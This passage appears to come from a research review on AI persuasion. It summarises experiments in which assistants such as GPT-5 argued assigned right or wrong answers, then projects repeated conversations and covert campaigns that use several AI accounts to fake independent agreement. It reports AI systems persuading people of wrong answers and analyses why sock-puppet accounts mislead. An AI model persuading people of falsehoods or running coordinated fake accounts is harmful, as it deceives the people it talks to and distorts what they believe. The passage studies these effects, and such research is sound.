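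The students talked to the same assistant repeatedly, but about a different question each time. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a familiar source, but not how they respond to a repeated claim.

To look for a truth advantage, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant disagreed with the participant and its record could not distort the comparison. Their statistical model gives these chances that a participant adopted the assistant's answer:

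| Participant's initial confidence | Assistant argued for the right answer | Assistant argued for the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

People with little confidence were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as into a right one. Among confident people, those who were right were much harder to persuade than those who were wrong. Confidence in a right answer probably reflected some real knowledge, which people could use against a bad argument. This fits the earlier finding that judging claims carefully helps most when people know something about them.

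Jones and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. The truth advantage also arose partly because the assistants sometimes gave up a false position but hardly ever a true one. However, the pattern among confident participants remained when the researchers left out conversations in which the assistant gave up its position.

The fourth experiment recruited Americans online and gave them all feedback. GPT-5 and human advisers argued for answers they had been assigned. On the final question, the human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%. GPT-5's smaller gap may mean that AI systems struggle less than people to defend a false answer, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

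All these persuasion rates are probably near the highest AI systems can achieve, because the questions were puzzles with surprising answers, which suit a fluent explainer, and nobody had much at stake.

### Repeated conversations about the same issue

A conversation persuades more than a single message, but the single message still has most of the effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, conversations with each of two models were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% and 52%. In *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to a person's conspiracy theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

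Most of the effect then fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants rated their views on UK policy again after five to ten months. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

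Further conversations might keep the effect going, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. A simple projection suggests what could happen. Suppose each conversation shifts a person's view by g points, and a share r of the total shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the shift just after each one settles at:

g / (1 − r)

If each monthly conversation shifts opinion by 10 points and 40% of the total shift remains a month later, the shift is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. Eventually it varies between about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. On these assumptions, regular contact would sustain a moderate change of opinion without increasing it indefinitely.

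The projection could be too high or too low. Later conversations may add less, because people have already heard the best arguments or have little room left to change their views. They may add more if claims from earlier conversations become more persuasive when repeated, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from experiments on single sentences.

### The same claim from many accounts

An AI operator could also have several accounts make the same claim to one person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI systems to hold text conversations with the public, and that such systems write a growing share of social media posts. None of the persuasion experiments described here tested the effect of repeating a claim to the same person across several AI conversations or accounts, so any estimate of that effect has to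 combine results from different settings.

Researchers have measured some of these effects in people. Repetition persuades even when the wording changes, and Weaver and colleagues (2007) found that people can judge an opinion to be more widespread after hearing the same person repeat it. An operator may therefore need fewer accounts than one might expect. Using several could mainly help to avoid suspicion, since readers trusted the microcredit founder less when he kept repeating himself.

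Several accounts making the same claim also look like independent evidence. Suppose an honest stranger is 1.5 times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. If five such strangers reached their views separately and all made the claim, the odds that it is true would be multiplied by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which should raise an undecided reader's belief from 50% to 88%. If one operator runs all five accounts, they provide no more evidence than a single stranger, and belief should rise to 60% at most. A reader who doesn't know about the operator can end up far too confident even if they reason correctly.

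We can only project whether campaigns of this kind would work outside the laboratory. The median conversation about UK policy lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid to take part. Few people may give that much time to a stranger who wants to discuss immigration. Platforms can also verify accounts and remove coordinated ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Short posts that repeat a claim take only a moment to read, so they may be more useful to a campaign than long conversations.

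An experiment could measure the effect of using multiple accounts. Participants would see some claims once, some three times from one AI account, and some once from each of three seemingly separate accounts. Half the claims in each group would be true, and the wording and total reading time would be the same for both kinds of repetition. A week later, participants would judge whether each claim was true and how many people believed it. Comparing one account with three would show how much the appearance of independence adds to the effect of repetition. The researchers could then reveal that one operator had run all the accounts and ask for the judgements again, to see whether people can discount the extra accounts.
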